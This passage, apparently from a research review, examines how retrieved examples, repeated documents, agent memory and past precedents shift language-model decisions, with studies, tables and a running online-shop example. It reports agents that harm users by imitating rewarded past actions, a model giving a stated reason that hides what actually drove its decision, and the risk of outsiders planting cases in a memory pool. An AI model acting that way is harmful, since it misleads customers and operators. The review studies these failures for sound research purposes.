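| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% | 9.5% |

Actions did not always follow stated positions. After research, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its positions but 9.9% of the actions it chose in related tasks, such as picking a restaurant that fits a stance on veganism.

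A model can reasonably change its position after a good argument from a political book or an opponent in a debate, but this doesn't explain all the changes in GPT-5's answers. Conservative texts moved its answers a net 7.2 points towards conservative positions, and progressive texts moved them a net 1.4 points towards progressive ones. Since 13.5% of its answers changed in all, roughly a third of the changes must have gone against the politics of the text. Some of those may be ordinary random variation, which repeat runs would reveal.

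Geng and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of relevant information from that of the text as a whole. In a few texts that had large effects, they blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most similar to each survey question. With the conservative texts, Grok still changed its answers in 83% to 90% of cases, compared with 90% originally. They conclude that the general framing matters more than specific information. However, a long book can make its case in sentences that don't resemble the survey question, and ten of the most similar sentences on their own still changed 77% of Grok's answers. We therefore can't tell whether the models had a reason to change their answers after reading or after debate.

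### How many opposing documents flip an answer

Repetition is a better test of whether models respond to reasons, because rewording a document adds no new evidence. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected web documents on both sides of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. The four models changed their answers on 10.4% to 21.5% of questions when the prompt included all the documents for a question.

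Naphade then tested the model on 200 questions with as many as ten added documents, all opposing its first answer. The documents were either distinct or rewordings of a single one.

| Model | Flipped by distinct documents | Average number needed | Flipped by rewordings | Average number needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 1.52 | 76.5% | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 1.44 | 75.6% | 2.24 |
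| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 1.27 | 69.8% | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 1.34 | 73.7% | 1.95 |

The averages exclude questions where the answer never flipped, which were about a third of the questions when the documents were distinct, so they don't show that one or two opposing documents are usually enough to flip an answer.

A flip after distinct documents is warranted in the sense that the documents contain reasons on a contested question. However, the prompt contained only one side, so an operator whose document store held balanced evidence would have little reason to welcome the new answer. When the documents are rewordings of the same text, only the first version adds a reason, so any flip that needed a second version is unwarranted. If the number of versions needed lies between 1 and 10 and averages m, the share of flips that needed more than one is at least (m − 1)/9. This is at least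 7% for Llama and 14% for Gemini.

Naphade concludes that repetition can sway models more than independent support does. The flip rates fit this, but the comparison may be uneven. Each question had fewer than five documents per side on average, so the distinct documents could run out while rewordings were still available. Still, the models did treat repeated evidence as if it were new, which gives some support to the earlier worry about a batch of near-identical complaints.

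Starting with one document on each side made the models less likely to change their answers, and for Llama it also reduced the effect of rewordings. Order still mattered slightly, with Llama 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the supporting document came first. This difference is unwarranted because both orders contain the same reasons, and it is the opposite of the recency bias seen with worked examples.

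An operator could not reliably sort such cases by asking the model which document swayed it. Naphade asked Llama to name the document whose removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. Llama was right on 26% of the questions.

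## What happens when a system retrieves its own past decisions?

In the cases so far, people wrote or selected the text in the prompt. Many systems also store their own decisions and retrieve them as examples for later cases. Researchers call this store memory and often build it into agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, names long-term consistency as the main reason for its early development. *Memory as Asset* (2026) goes further and claims that agents without memory cannot develop "consistent preferences". A system that follows its own past decisions will look consistent, but it may have made the first of those decisions by chance.

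### How an early decision becomes the standing one

The system decides a case, stores the decision, retrieves it when a similar case comes in, and follows it. It then stores the new decision too, so the pool now holds two cases that favour the same outcome. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) writes this loop as a pair of equations. Leaving out the terms for goals and observations, and with M_t for the pool when case x_t arrives, they are

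$$y_t=f\big(x_t,R(M_t,x_t)\big),\qquad M_{t+1}=U(M_t,x_t,y_t,r_t)$$

R is the retriever, y_t is the decision, r_t is any feedback on it, and U is the rule for updating the pool.

Suppose the online shop starts its assistant with an empty pool, and its policy allows either a refund or credit for a cracked jug. The model leans neither way, so its first decision is a coin toss. If that toss gives a refund, the belief formula from earlier, with the same invented values (b = 0, γ = 1, α = 0.5), shows how the refund establishes itself:

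| Refunds in the prompt | Probability of another refund |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.85 |

The first four customers all get the same remedy half the time, compared with one time in eight if the assistant had no memory. At temperature zero, every later customer gets the same remedy as the first.

Suppose a second shop installs an identical copy, also with an empty pool. In both shops, the retriever returns at most three cases, and the first three complaints remain the closest matches for all later ones. The next table shows the expected agreement between two later decisions on the same complaint, first for a model with no leaning and then for one with a mild leaning towards refunds (b = 1).

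| Refund probability without memory | Agreement without memory | Same copy, with memory | Two copies, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

In the first row, memory makes each copy more consistent with itself but doesn't increase agreement between the two copies. The gap of 0.16 between self-agreement and agreement across copies is again twice the variance of the refund probability, here across histories. In the second row, memory strengthens a tendency the model already had, so agreement between the copies also rises.

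A tester who sees only one copy cannot tell these situations apart. A model without memory would also have an agreement rate of 0.66 if it chose refunds 78% of the time.

Equal treatment is a reason to follow the record, but the assistant's later decisions add no evidence that a refund is the better remedy. If each one merely copies the first, ten stored refund decisions provide only as much evidence as one independent case.

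### Runs that start alike and drift apart

Real agents show this kind of divergence. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) let an agent store its successful attempts and retrieve them as examples. This raised average success from 73% to 89% on household tasks in a text-based world and from 75% to 79% on database queries. But five runs of the same procedure on the database queries ended with noticeably different success rates.

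The researchers give two causes. Random variation in the model's output produced different first attempts, and the loop then amplified the differences. An early success makes later attempts more likely to use the same approach. The researchers measured success rates, so the runs could have differed even more in how the agent solved each task.

Their remedy is to periodically replace the worst-performing pool with a copy of the best one, which requires a success score. But if one shop's assistant always grants refunds and the other's always grants credit, neither is more successful by the policy's own standard.

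Customer ratings could supply a score, but they might favour refunds for reasons unrelated to the policy. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe a service agent that learns from its record that refunds earn good feedback and begins to offer them to customers who never asked. To test for such effects, they wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that resembled past successes but harmed the user or the business. The researchers wrote these records to contain a tempting shortcut, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary records mislead a model.

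### Measuring experience-following

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) call it experience-following when an agent with memory gives similar outputs for similar inputs. They studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks on networked devices.

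For each task, they compared the new input with the retrieved input and the new output with the retrieved output. With the hospital agent, input similarity is the highest cosine similarity between the task and a retrieved case. Output similarity is the score that a plagiarism detector gives the new code when it compares it with the code in that case. With the driving agent, the similarity of two paths v₁ and v₂ is

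$$e^{-\lVert v_1-v_2\rVert^2}$$

This is 1 for identical paths and approaches 0 as they move apart.

As agents added cases to their pools, the retrieved inputs became more similar to the current ones, and the agents' outputs became more similar to the retrieved outputs. The correlation was strong, but it's weaker evidence than it looks because Xiong and colleagues compared running averages over the whole sequence of tasks. Two averages that both rise as the pool fills will correlate even if input and output similarity are only weakly related on individual tasks. Similar tasks also call for similar outputs, with or without memory. A stricter test would keep the task and the retrieved input fixed and change only the stored output, as the study of the copying effect did with mislabelled copies.

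The researchers also compared four rules for what enters the pool. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right.

| Storage rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing to the starting pool | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add every decision | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what an automatic check by a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
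| Add what passes a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

When it stored every decision, the hospital agent got 87% of its tasks wrong, so wrong answers made up most of its pool of about 2,400 cases. *Hippo* (2026) reports a similar decline in an agent that kept lessons from both successes and failures. That agent eventually performed worse than one with no memory.

Deleting cases helped only when the agent could tell good ones from bad. One rule deletes cases that the retriever has seldom returned recently. It shrank the pools by at least 60% and changed accuracy by less than two points. Another rule deletes a case after several retrievals if the tasks that used it went badly on average. This raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% when results were scored against known answers, but lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model scored them.

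Neither rule would help the shop undo its first arbitrary choice between refund and credit. The first rule keeps whatever the retriever already returns, and the second needs a known correct answer, which these cases do not have.

### How stored errors spread

If a retrieved case contains an error, the agent may repeat the error and store the result, which can then mislead a later task. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. To measure it, they compared the driving agent with an error-free version that was given the same retrieved cases for each task, but with the correct path in each case.

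From the start, the agent did worse with its own stored paths than with the correct ones. When it stored every decision, or whatever the language model approved, the gap widened over the run. With the strict check, the gap narrowed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own paths. Because only the stored outputs differed, this comparison is stronger evidence that the agent follows its record than the correlation is. The widening gap fits error propagation, but errors in retrieved paths may also have carried more weight in later tasks because those tasks had closer matches in the pool.

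Many agents also store rules or summaries that they infer from past attempts. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, argue that a mistake in such a rule can persist after the rule is deleted. Suppose the shop's assistant infers that broken goods always earn credit and applies this to ten complaints. A manager deletes the rule, but the ten decisions stay in the record, and the assistant writes the same rule again when it next summarises the record. The researchers call this error reproduction.

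They break the process into three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the records behind a new rule include some made under a faulty rule. Let α be the chance that the new rule is then faulty too, and η the chance that the system stores it. The probability of all three is

$$q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the product is 0.18 for each new rule. Deleting the old rule does not bring q to zero, because the records made under it remain.

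Their alternative, anti-persistence, sets η to zero. The agent keeps records of its attempts and their outcomes but stores no rules. For each task, a selector uses what worked on similar tasks to choose one of four options: show the raw records, extract patterns from successes, draw up a strategy from successes, or write warnings based on failures. The agent discards any such guidance when the task ends.

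Wang and colleagues tested this with three open models on text versions of household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Each agent practiced for ten rounds and then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen. The table gives average success over the nine combinations of model and task type.

| What the agent stores | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules only | 49.0% |
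| Records and rules | 49.3% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records only, with temporary guidance (anti-persistence) | 59.9% |

Every kind of memory did better than none on average, despite the paper's title. But adding stored rules to stored records lowered success by 4.2 points. In a closer comparison, agents wrote guidance for each task and either kept it or threw it away. On two task types, throwing it away raised success by 28.0 and 12.3 points for Llama-4-Scout and by 3.3 and 6.7 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

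These gains show that storing rules did harm, but not that errors led to more errors. A bad rule could do the same damage if the agent kept retrieving it. To look for direct evidence that errors spread between rules, Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if success was at least five points lower on tasks where the agent retrieved it than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, rules descended from a flagged rule were flagged more often than the rest, by up to 55 percentage points. But a sound rule will look harmful if the agent retrieves it mainly on hard tasks, and so will a later rule drawn from the same tasks. The researchers do not claim a causal effect or report group sizes for the comparison.

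Anti-persistence would not stop the shop's arbitrary first refund decision from influencing later ones either, because the agent keeps those decisions as records. Wang and colleagues accept that old mistakes can still reach new guidance through such records.

### A questionnaire with the earlier answers in view

All these studies judge agents by whether they succeed. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead tested how consistently a model answers questions with no correct answer when it can see its earlier answers. The researchers gave seven models a personality questionnaire of 120 statements, such as "You love to daydream". For each statement, the model chose one of five options, from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". In one condition, each statement came in a fresh prompt. In the other, the prompt also included all the earlier statements and the model's answers to them,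 so no retriever was involved.

The researchers ran the questionnaire three times per condition while varying one thing, such as the temperature or the wording of the options. The table gives the share of statements that received the same score in all three runs, first without the earlier answers and then with them.

| Model | Options reworded | Instructions reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11.7% → 70.0% | 25.8% → 20.8% |
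| GPT-4-Turbo | 69.2% → 92.5% | 52.5% → 32.5% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 59.2% → 75.8% | 45.8% → 65.8% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 25.0% → 34.2% | 25.8% → 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% → 45.8% | 39.2% → 16.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.2% → 83.3% | 13.3% → 76.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 61.7% → 36.7% | 43.3% → 43.3% |

Across all five kinds of variation, seeing the earlier answers raised agreement in 26 of 35 comparisons and lowered it in eight. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model the researchers tested separately, agreement fell from 64.2% to 14.2%. They suggest that it guessed what the earlier answers called for and guessed differently each time.

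Each run had its own record, so the runs were like separate copies of the shop's assistant. The higher agreement between them might therefore mean that the models had real leanings, which the record strengthened. It could also come from a simpler habit of repeating the same letter. The letters kept their meanings when the options were reworded or reordered, with A always the strongest agreement and E the strongest disagreement, so a model that answered "B" to everything would get a perfect score for consistency.

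Sandhan and colleagues tested for imitation by planting false answers. The models had chosen option C, the neutral answer, for only two or three of the 120 statements. The researchers then changed every earlier answer in the prompt to C. Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to C completely, so the false record could override whatever leaning they had. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose C 30 to 35 times, a change in about a quarter of their answers. The record had less effect on these two models, possibly because 119 identical neutral answers are unusual.

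The models also gave similar answers to statements with similar meanings, but they often failed to give opposite answers to opposite statements, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". This pattern would result from repeating an earlier answer rather than from having a settled view of other people.

However, seeing earlier answers made role-play slightly more accurate. When GPT-3.5-Turbo played 32 fictional characters, its average error against human ratings of their personalities fell from 6.94 to 6.45, compared with 8.21 for random answers. Some of the added consistency therefore reflected the characters. But agreement between runs rose much more, from 34.8% to 51.0% of answers, so most of the gain in consistency may not have come from more accurate role-play.

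### What agreement can show when the system has a memory

High agreement in a system with memory can show that customers with the same complaint get the same remedy. This matters in its own right, but it doesn't establish whether the model would have chosen that remedy without the record.

If the shop's assistant stores its decisions during a test, the second run of a prompt can retrieve the answer from the first, and that alone raises repeat-run agreement. Wang and colleagues prevented this by freezing the pool during the test, but decisions already in a frozen pool still influence the answers.

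A model may also keep giving the same answers about its own character while its behaviour changes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played assigned personas through long conversations. For the most pronounced personas, the models' questionnaire ratings of themselves rose by an average of 0.2 points between the sixth and eighteenth turns, while observer ratings fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the persona.

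A tester has to vary the history to find out where a standing choice came from. The CAPE study did this on a small scale by changing the order of the questions. The personality profiles of the two GPT models hardly changed, but those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B shifted considerably, especially when questions about the same trait were grouped together.

The shop could start ten copies of its assistant with empty pools, give each the same 200 complaints in a different random order, then freeze the pools and ask all ten about the cracked jug. If nearly all of them choose a refund, the preference probably came from the model, the instruction or the complaints themselves. If about half choose a refund and half choose credit, and each copy gives the same answer when asked again, the order of the complaints determined the choice.

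## What does instability mean for systems in use?

### Different decisions for the same request

If the online shop's assistant refunds one customer for a cracked jug and gives the next one credit, the second has grounds to complain, even though the policy allows both. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how far past cases can cause such differences in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a written policy, a request and three past cases, then changed either the decisions recorded in the cases or the facts. The policies paraphrase real ones, such as Best Buy's returns policy, but the requests are invented.

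In one request, a customer asks the games store Steam to refund a game after three hours of play because an update removed a feature advertised on the store page. The paraphrased policy guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours and leaves other requests to the reviewer's discretion. The model approved the request in none of six runs when three similar past cases ended in denial, and in all six when the same cases ended in approval.

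The full test used 65 requests that were close calls for DeepSeek. Without past cases, it approved them 55.1% of the time. The table shows its approval rate when it was given three past cases nearly identical to the request.

| Decisions recorded in the past cases | Facts of the past cases support approval | Facts of the past cases support denial |
|---|---|---|
| All approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
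| All denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Switching the recorded decisions in the past cases from denial to approval raised the approval rate by about 42 percentage points on average. But when the facts of those cases deserved approval, the model was less likely to approve the new request, possibly because a request made after three hours of play looks worse next to three from customers who played for under two hours.

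Where a policy leaves room for discretion, recorded decisions are legitimate evidence of how staff use that discretion, so some of the 42 points may be warranted. The effect of the facts is harder to defend. Among the 40 requests that human annotators judged, the facts lowered approval by about as much on those the annotators would have approved (24.6 points) as on those they would have denied (23.3 points).

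If every past decision is correct, the two effects partly cancel. The approval rate is then 44.1% when the retriever finds past approvals and 28.7% when it finds past denials, so at least 15% of these close cases would end differently depending on which kind it found.

Other models also followed the recorded decisions. On the same 65 requests, the effect was 32.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. On a second set of requests, which used invented policies, the effect was 53.7 points for DeepSeek and about 31 for both Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Letting DeepSeek reason first reduced the effect on that set to 37.5 points.

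The effect depends heavily on how similar the past cases are to the current request. For DeepSeek, it fell from 42.7 to 9.0 points when the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. With those cases, it was only 4.0 points on requests outside the selected close calls. A retriever searches for near-copies of the current request, but a real pool may not contain any.

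Another experiment came closer to a live system because a BM25 retriever picked three past cases from a pool of 468. Yao and colleagues reversed a random quarter of the recorded decisions, which moved DeepSeek's new decisions a net 18.3 points toward the errors, even though about 42% of random sets of three would contain no error (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). When the errors were among the cases the retriever ranked highest, the shift was 40.2 points. If outsiders can write to the pool, they could plant such cases.

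Treating people differently is harmless when they have no reason to care which outcome they get, such as when the assistant chooses between two equally good couriers.

### Differences between groups

Arbitrary differences between individuals do not necessarily add up to a disadvantage for any group. Priest (2026) tested this in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, using US consumers' complaints about financial companies. Two GPT models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest a particular age, education, income level and type of area. Three systems then chose between money, another remedy and no action.

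Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Yet the share of complaints awarded money differed by at most half a percentage point between old and young, more and less educated, or richer and poorer styles. An audit that compared only these shares would have missed most of the instability. The prompts contained no examples, so these figures show the effect of wording alone.

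Examples can create larger gaps between groups. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three now-old vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. One task was to say whether a skin lesion was malignant, and the other to spot a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. Each prompt included labelled images of other patients. The researchers kept the number of examples fixed and varied the share of each group's examples that had a positive diagnosis.

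In most of the tests, the models learned that the condition was more common in one group and applied this to new patients. On the skin images, the gap between the average predictions for light and dark skin reached about 30 percentage points. On the X-rays, the gap between the sexes reached about 10 points. These gaps were wrong because the condition was equally common in both groups of test patients, though a clinic might want a model to learn such a difference when it is real.

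Balancing the examples did not always prevent a gap. Without examples, GPT-4o's predictions hardly differed by skin tone. Given examples with the same malignancy rate in both groups, it predicted malignancy about 10 points more often for dark skin. Gemini had a gap of about 20 points in the same direction without examples, and balanced examples reduced it slightly. On the X-rays, neither model developed a noticeable gap between the sexes when the examples were balanced.

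Adding examples made GPT-4o better at diagnosing patients with dark skin and worse at diagnosing those with light skin. This happened whether the examples showed only dark skin, only light skin or equal numbers of both, so an operator could not have predicted from the examples which patients would benefit.

Xu and colleagues suggest that skin tone had more influence than sex because the models could recognise it more reliably. That is plausible, but two tasks are too few to establish it. The skin test also had only 104 images, and the researchers repeated the tests of unequal diagnosis rates with three random draws of examples.

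They did not use a retriever. One that searches for similar images would probably return mostly patients with the same skin tone, so a skewed record for that group could fill the whole prompt. Priest points out that vocabulary and grammar vary with age, education and social class, so a retriever that compares wording could match customers with others of a similar background, and the model could then repeat the way staff treated them. Neither study tested this.

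### Unreliable automated judges

Companies use language models as judges to compare systems and decide whether a new version is good enough to release. Some judges, including those that imitate one evaluator, as PersonaJudge does, receive examples of earlier judgments. If the examples affect the verdict, the same answer may pass with one set of examples and fail with another.

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested how a single example in the prompt affects an LLM judge's accuracy. The judges scored four answers to each of about 1,750 questions on a scale of one to ten, and a judgment counted as right only if the correct answer scored higher than the other three. In some conditions, the prompt also contained a randomly chosen question with an answer and its score. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy.

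| Scored example in the prompt | One score per answer | Average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| A correct answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| An incorrect answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| An answer from another category of question | 72.4% | 81.7% |

A scored example raised accuracy by one or two points when the judge scored each answer once, but made almost no difference when the judge averaged eight scores. An example from another category helped as much as a correct answer from the same category, so the example probably calibrated the judge's scale rather than providing information about the task.

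Many verdicts could have changed with little effect on these averages. By the limits used earlier for accuracies, adding an incorrect answer could have changed the winner on 2% to 55% of the questions. The study does not report how often the winner changed or compare several examples on the same question, so it shows a small average benefit but not how stable the judge is.

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, asked models for individual verdicts on whether 308 research ideas were novel. Half the ideas came from papers that conference reviewers had praised for originality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated the other half in a single attempt, and the researchers assumed that these were not novel. An expert checked 30 of the generated ideas and agreed that none were novel.

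In one condition, the judge also received five abstracts of related work. These are documents rather than worked examples. For GPT-5.4, retrieval turned 22 correct verdicts into wrong ones, yet its overall score rose from 70.5 to 72.5, a difference that could be chance. The score is an average of F1 for the two kinds of idea, and the published F1 values imply these counts:

| GPT-5.4's verdicts | Without abstracts | With abstracts |
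|---|---|---|
| Human ideas correctly judged novel | 70 of 154 | 81 of 154 |
| Generated ideas correctly judged not novel | 154 of 154 | 146 of 154 |
| Total errors | 84 | 81 |

Retrieval introduced 22 new errors, but total errors fell by three, so it must also have corrected 25 verdicts. It therefore changed 47 of the 308 verdicts, or 15%. Some of these changes may be random, although each verdict was the majority of three calls.

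Sternlicht and colleagues read the judge's reasoning in ten of the 22 new errors, choosing only cases where all three calls had agreed both before and after retrieval. They found three patterns:

- One retrieved paper resembled the main idea, and the judge dismissed everything else as a small extension.
- The judge matched each part of an idea to a different paper and called the whole a simple combination, although reviewers had considered the combination original.
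- The judge had recognised a generated idea as a mixture of familiar parts, but called it novel once it saw that none of the five papers covered all of it.

A close earlier paper is a good reason to doubt an idea's novelty, so some of the first group may be reasonable disagreements with the reviewers. Failing to find the whole idea in five abstracts is very weak evidence that it is new. The researchers think the prompt encouraged the judge to make this inference by telling it to assess novelty in relation to the papers provided. The same inference may have produced some of the 25 corrections, because the number of ideas judged novel rose from 70 to 89.

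Better search did not clearly help. A judge built on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web searches, scored about the same as one built on GPT-5.4 with five abstracts.

Changed verdicts do little harm if a team needs only an overall winner and the errors cancel out, as in the ten runs of Gemini that all picked the same winner. Teams should check this. When Sternlicht and colleagues used judges to compare two idea generators, changing only the prompt's wording shifted one generator's share of wins by up to 29 points. Individual verdicts matter more when a judge decides which research ideas a team will pursue.

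### Test results that expire

An operator usually tests a system before putting it into use. With retrieved examples, the test covers the example pool and the retriever as well as the model. Adding cases to the pool or replacing the embedding model therefore produces an untested system, whose decisions can differ even if the model and its instruction stay the same.

Suppose the shop grows until its assistant makes 10,000 decisions a day, and a pool update changes 3% of them. Then 300 customers a day get a different outcome than they would have before the update. If 1% of decisions would have changed on a rerun anyway, the update accounts for about 200 of the 300.

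The shop's accuracy figures may not show any of this. If all 10,000 decisions are about warranty cover, and the update corrects 150 and makes 150 others wrong, accuracy stays the same. A test set of 500 questions would contain about 15 changed answers. If eight became correct and seven became wrong, accuracy would rise by 0.2 points.

Updating the documents a system searches can change its answers. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) kept the model fixed and expanded the document collection. To exclude random variation, it counted an answer as changed only if the difference in meaning persisted over repeated runs. By this count, answers changed on 40 of 400 questions in one dataset (10%) and 5 of 200 in another (2.5%). This strict criterion was chosen after the data had been seen, so the exact rates need confirmation. The paper also warns that improvements and new errors can cancel out,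 leaving the operator's dashboard unchanged.

The hypothetical 3% rate is therefore within the range for documents, but worked examples could produce a higher or lower rate. A system like Comcast's, which proposes solutions based on similar past issues, would need its own measurement.

Replacing the retriever calls for the same kind of check. In the earlier comparison of three encoders, any two shared only about half of their top 50 documents. *RAGFlip* (2026) therefore compares results for each query before and after such a replacement to find queries that the old retriever handled better. *RAGOps* (2025), a guide to running retrieval systems, lists new embedding methods and shifts in the data among the changes that can trigger another round of tests.

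Small updates are easier to miss. Three new complaints in a pool of thousands would probably not count as a shift in the data, but when a customer has a similar complaint, they can replace every example in the prompt.

A changed decision after an update is welcome when it corrects an error or follows a new policy. If all 300 changed decisions were corrections, the update would be a success.

### Decisions nobody can reconstruct

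Suppose a customer asks in June why the shop gave her credit in March. If the shop kept only her complaint and the decision, rerunning the complaint will retrieve June's examples and may produce a refund. That would not show whether the March decision was a mistake, because the assistant used different examples in March. *RAGOps* describes the same problem for documents, where one query can return different material on different runs.

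A list of the retrieved cases' reference numbers may not be enough either, because staff could have corrected a decision or deleted a case since March. To reconstruct the prompt, the shop needs the examples as they read at the time and in the same order, along with the instruction, the model version and the sampling settings.

Rerunning the exact prompt may not reproduce the decision, because a model's output can vary even at temperature zero. Lail and Markham raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1% at temperature zero by averaging eight scores, which would have made no difference if the scores had been identical. The shop would have to run the March prompt several times and report how often it leads to credit.

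The shop could still use the saved prompt to test an explanation. It could reverse the decisions in the retrieved cases, as Yao and colleagues did, and see whether the new decision changes. This is more reliable than asking the model which text mattered, a question Llama usually got wrong in the earlier test.

The model's stated reason can also mislead. When DeepSeek approved the Steam refund, it cited similar past cases but also wrote that the removed feature was a valid ground under the policy's discretionary rule. The same feature was missing in the runs where it denied the refund, and those runs differed only in the decisions recorded for the past cases. A customer who read the reason would not learn that the decisions in three other people's cases had determined the decision in hers.

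A missing record matters little if the assistant only drafts replies that an employee checks and rewrites, because the employee can explain the final decision. It also matters less if a request would get the same answer with any example set the retriever could plausibly have returned, but the shop can identify such requests only by testing them.

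## What makes choices more stable, and at what cost?

### Stating the rule

The simplest way to keep stray examples from determining the assistant's choice is to write the rule into the prompt. If the online shop's instruction states that, since Monday, customers get store credit for goods broken in transit, the assistant doesn't have to infer this from whichever complaints the retriever returns. It can also give less weight to older refunds if each stored case includes its date. In *Right vs. Right*, a stated rule changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices nearly twice as often as the best set of examples did.

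Other text in the prompt can still influence choices when the rule is stated. Zheng and colleagues spelled out the rule in their product tasks, but reviews that praised the wrong product or criticised the right one still raised the average probability of a wrong choice from 9.1% to 19.9%. The increase was 13.5 percentage points when the wrong product failed a requirement and 8.1 points when it met them all but cost more. The products that failed a requirement were also cheaper, which may have made a model more likely to pick them when selecting for the lowest price.

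Writing a rule takes almost no computing, but somebody has to know what the rule is. The shop's policy lets staff choose between a refund and credit, and a rule that settled every case would remove that discretion. Where discretion remains, examples still influence choices, as they did when Yao and colleagues put the written policy in the prompt. Dana may also be unable to put her own rule into words, which would be a good reason to collect examples of her decisions.

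### Reminders to be critical or objective

An even simpler measure is to add a general warning. Zheng and colleagues tested two such warnings on five open models. For choices between a cautious and a less cautious action, they added "When using external information, evaluate it critically." The table shows the average share of less cautious choices.

| Report in the prompt | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
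|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 34.2% |
| Failures | 28.6% | 25.4% |
| Successes | 64.2% | 57.1% |

Measured against the condition with no report, the effect of failure reports fell about 37%, from 14.1 to 8.9 points, while the effect of success reports rose slightly, from 21.5 to 22.9 points.

Much of the apparent improvement comes from a change in the baseline. The reminder made the models more cautious even when there was nothing to be critical of, which left less room for failure reports to increase their caution. The researchers call this "baseline-induced pseudo-robustness". Comparing the two kinds of report directly avoids the problem because the baseline cancels out. The gap between them fell from 35.6 to 31.7 points, or only 11%. Even the 37% reduction is uncertain, with a p-value of 0.067 after correction for multiple tests.

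The reminder worked better at the start of the user's message than in the system message, where developers usually put standing instructions. It reduced the effect of failure reports by 7.3 points in the user's message and 3.2 points in the system message. But it also lowered the starting rate more in the user's message, by 12.3 points compared with 4.6.

For the Reddit comments, the added sentence was "Please remain objective when answering this question." It narrowed the gap between opposing opinions from 55.5 to 46.5 points on housing, from 39.9 to 32.1 on energy and from 27.8 to 23.7 on work. These reductions of 15% to 20% don't depend on a baseline. But with Llama, the effect of comments in favour of buying a home grew from 27.7 to 29.3 points.

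Neither test used worked examples, and a warning may work less well with them. Examples are supposed to influence the choice, and a general instruction to be critical or objective doesn't identify which ones the model should ignore.

Zheng and colleagues also propose, but have not tested, separating research from judgment. The model would gather the relevant facts and their sources in one call, then decide in a second call with a fresh prompt containing only those facts and the criteria. In the shop, the first call could extract the policy in force and the cause of the damage, leaving out the wording of old complaints. This would at least double the number of calls, and the first call could drop or distort something important.

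### Voting over several example sets

A system can also run the same query with several example sets and take the most common choice. Suppose that a share p of the possible sets leads the model to option A. If the system draws m sets independently, with m odd, the majority chooses A with probability

$$P_m=\sum_{j=(m+1)/2}^{m}\binom{m}{j}p^j(1-p)^{m-j}$$

The shop's cracked-jug complaint provides a case with p = 0.7. After the two credit cases entered the pool, the five closest complaints contained three refunds and two credits. There are ten ways to pick three of these five, and seven of them contain a majority of refunds. A model that follows the most common decision would therefore choose a refund with 70% of the sets. Voting would have these effects:

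| Sets per vote | Vote gives a refund | Two votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 66% |
| 5 | 84% | 73% |
| 9 | 90% | 82% |
| 25 | 98% | 97% |

Taking a majority vote across five sets of retrieved examples raises agreement from 58% to 73%, but takes five runs instead of one. The system can stop as soon as one option has three votes, since the remaining runs can't change the result. It then needs an average of 3.9 runs for this complaint and 3.1 for one where 98% of sets lead to the same choice.

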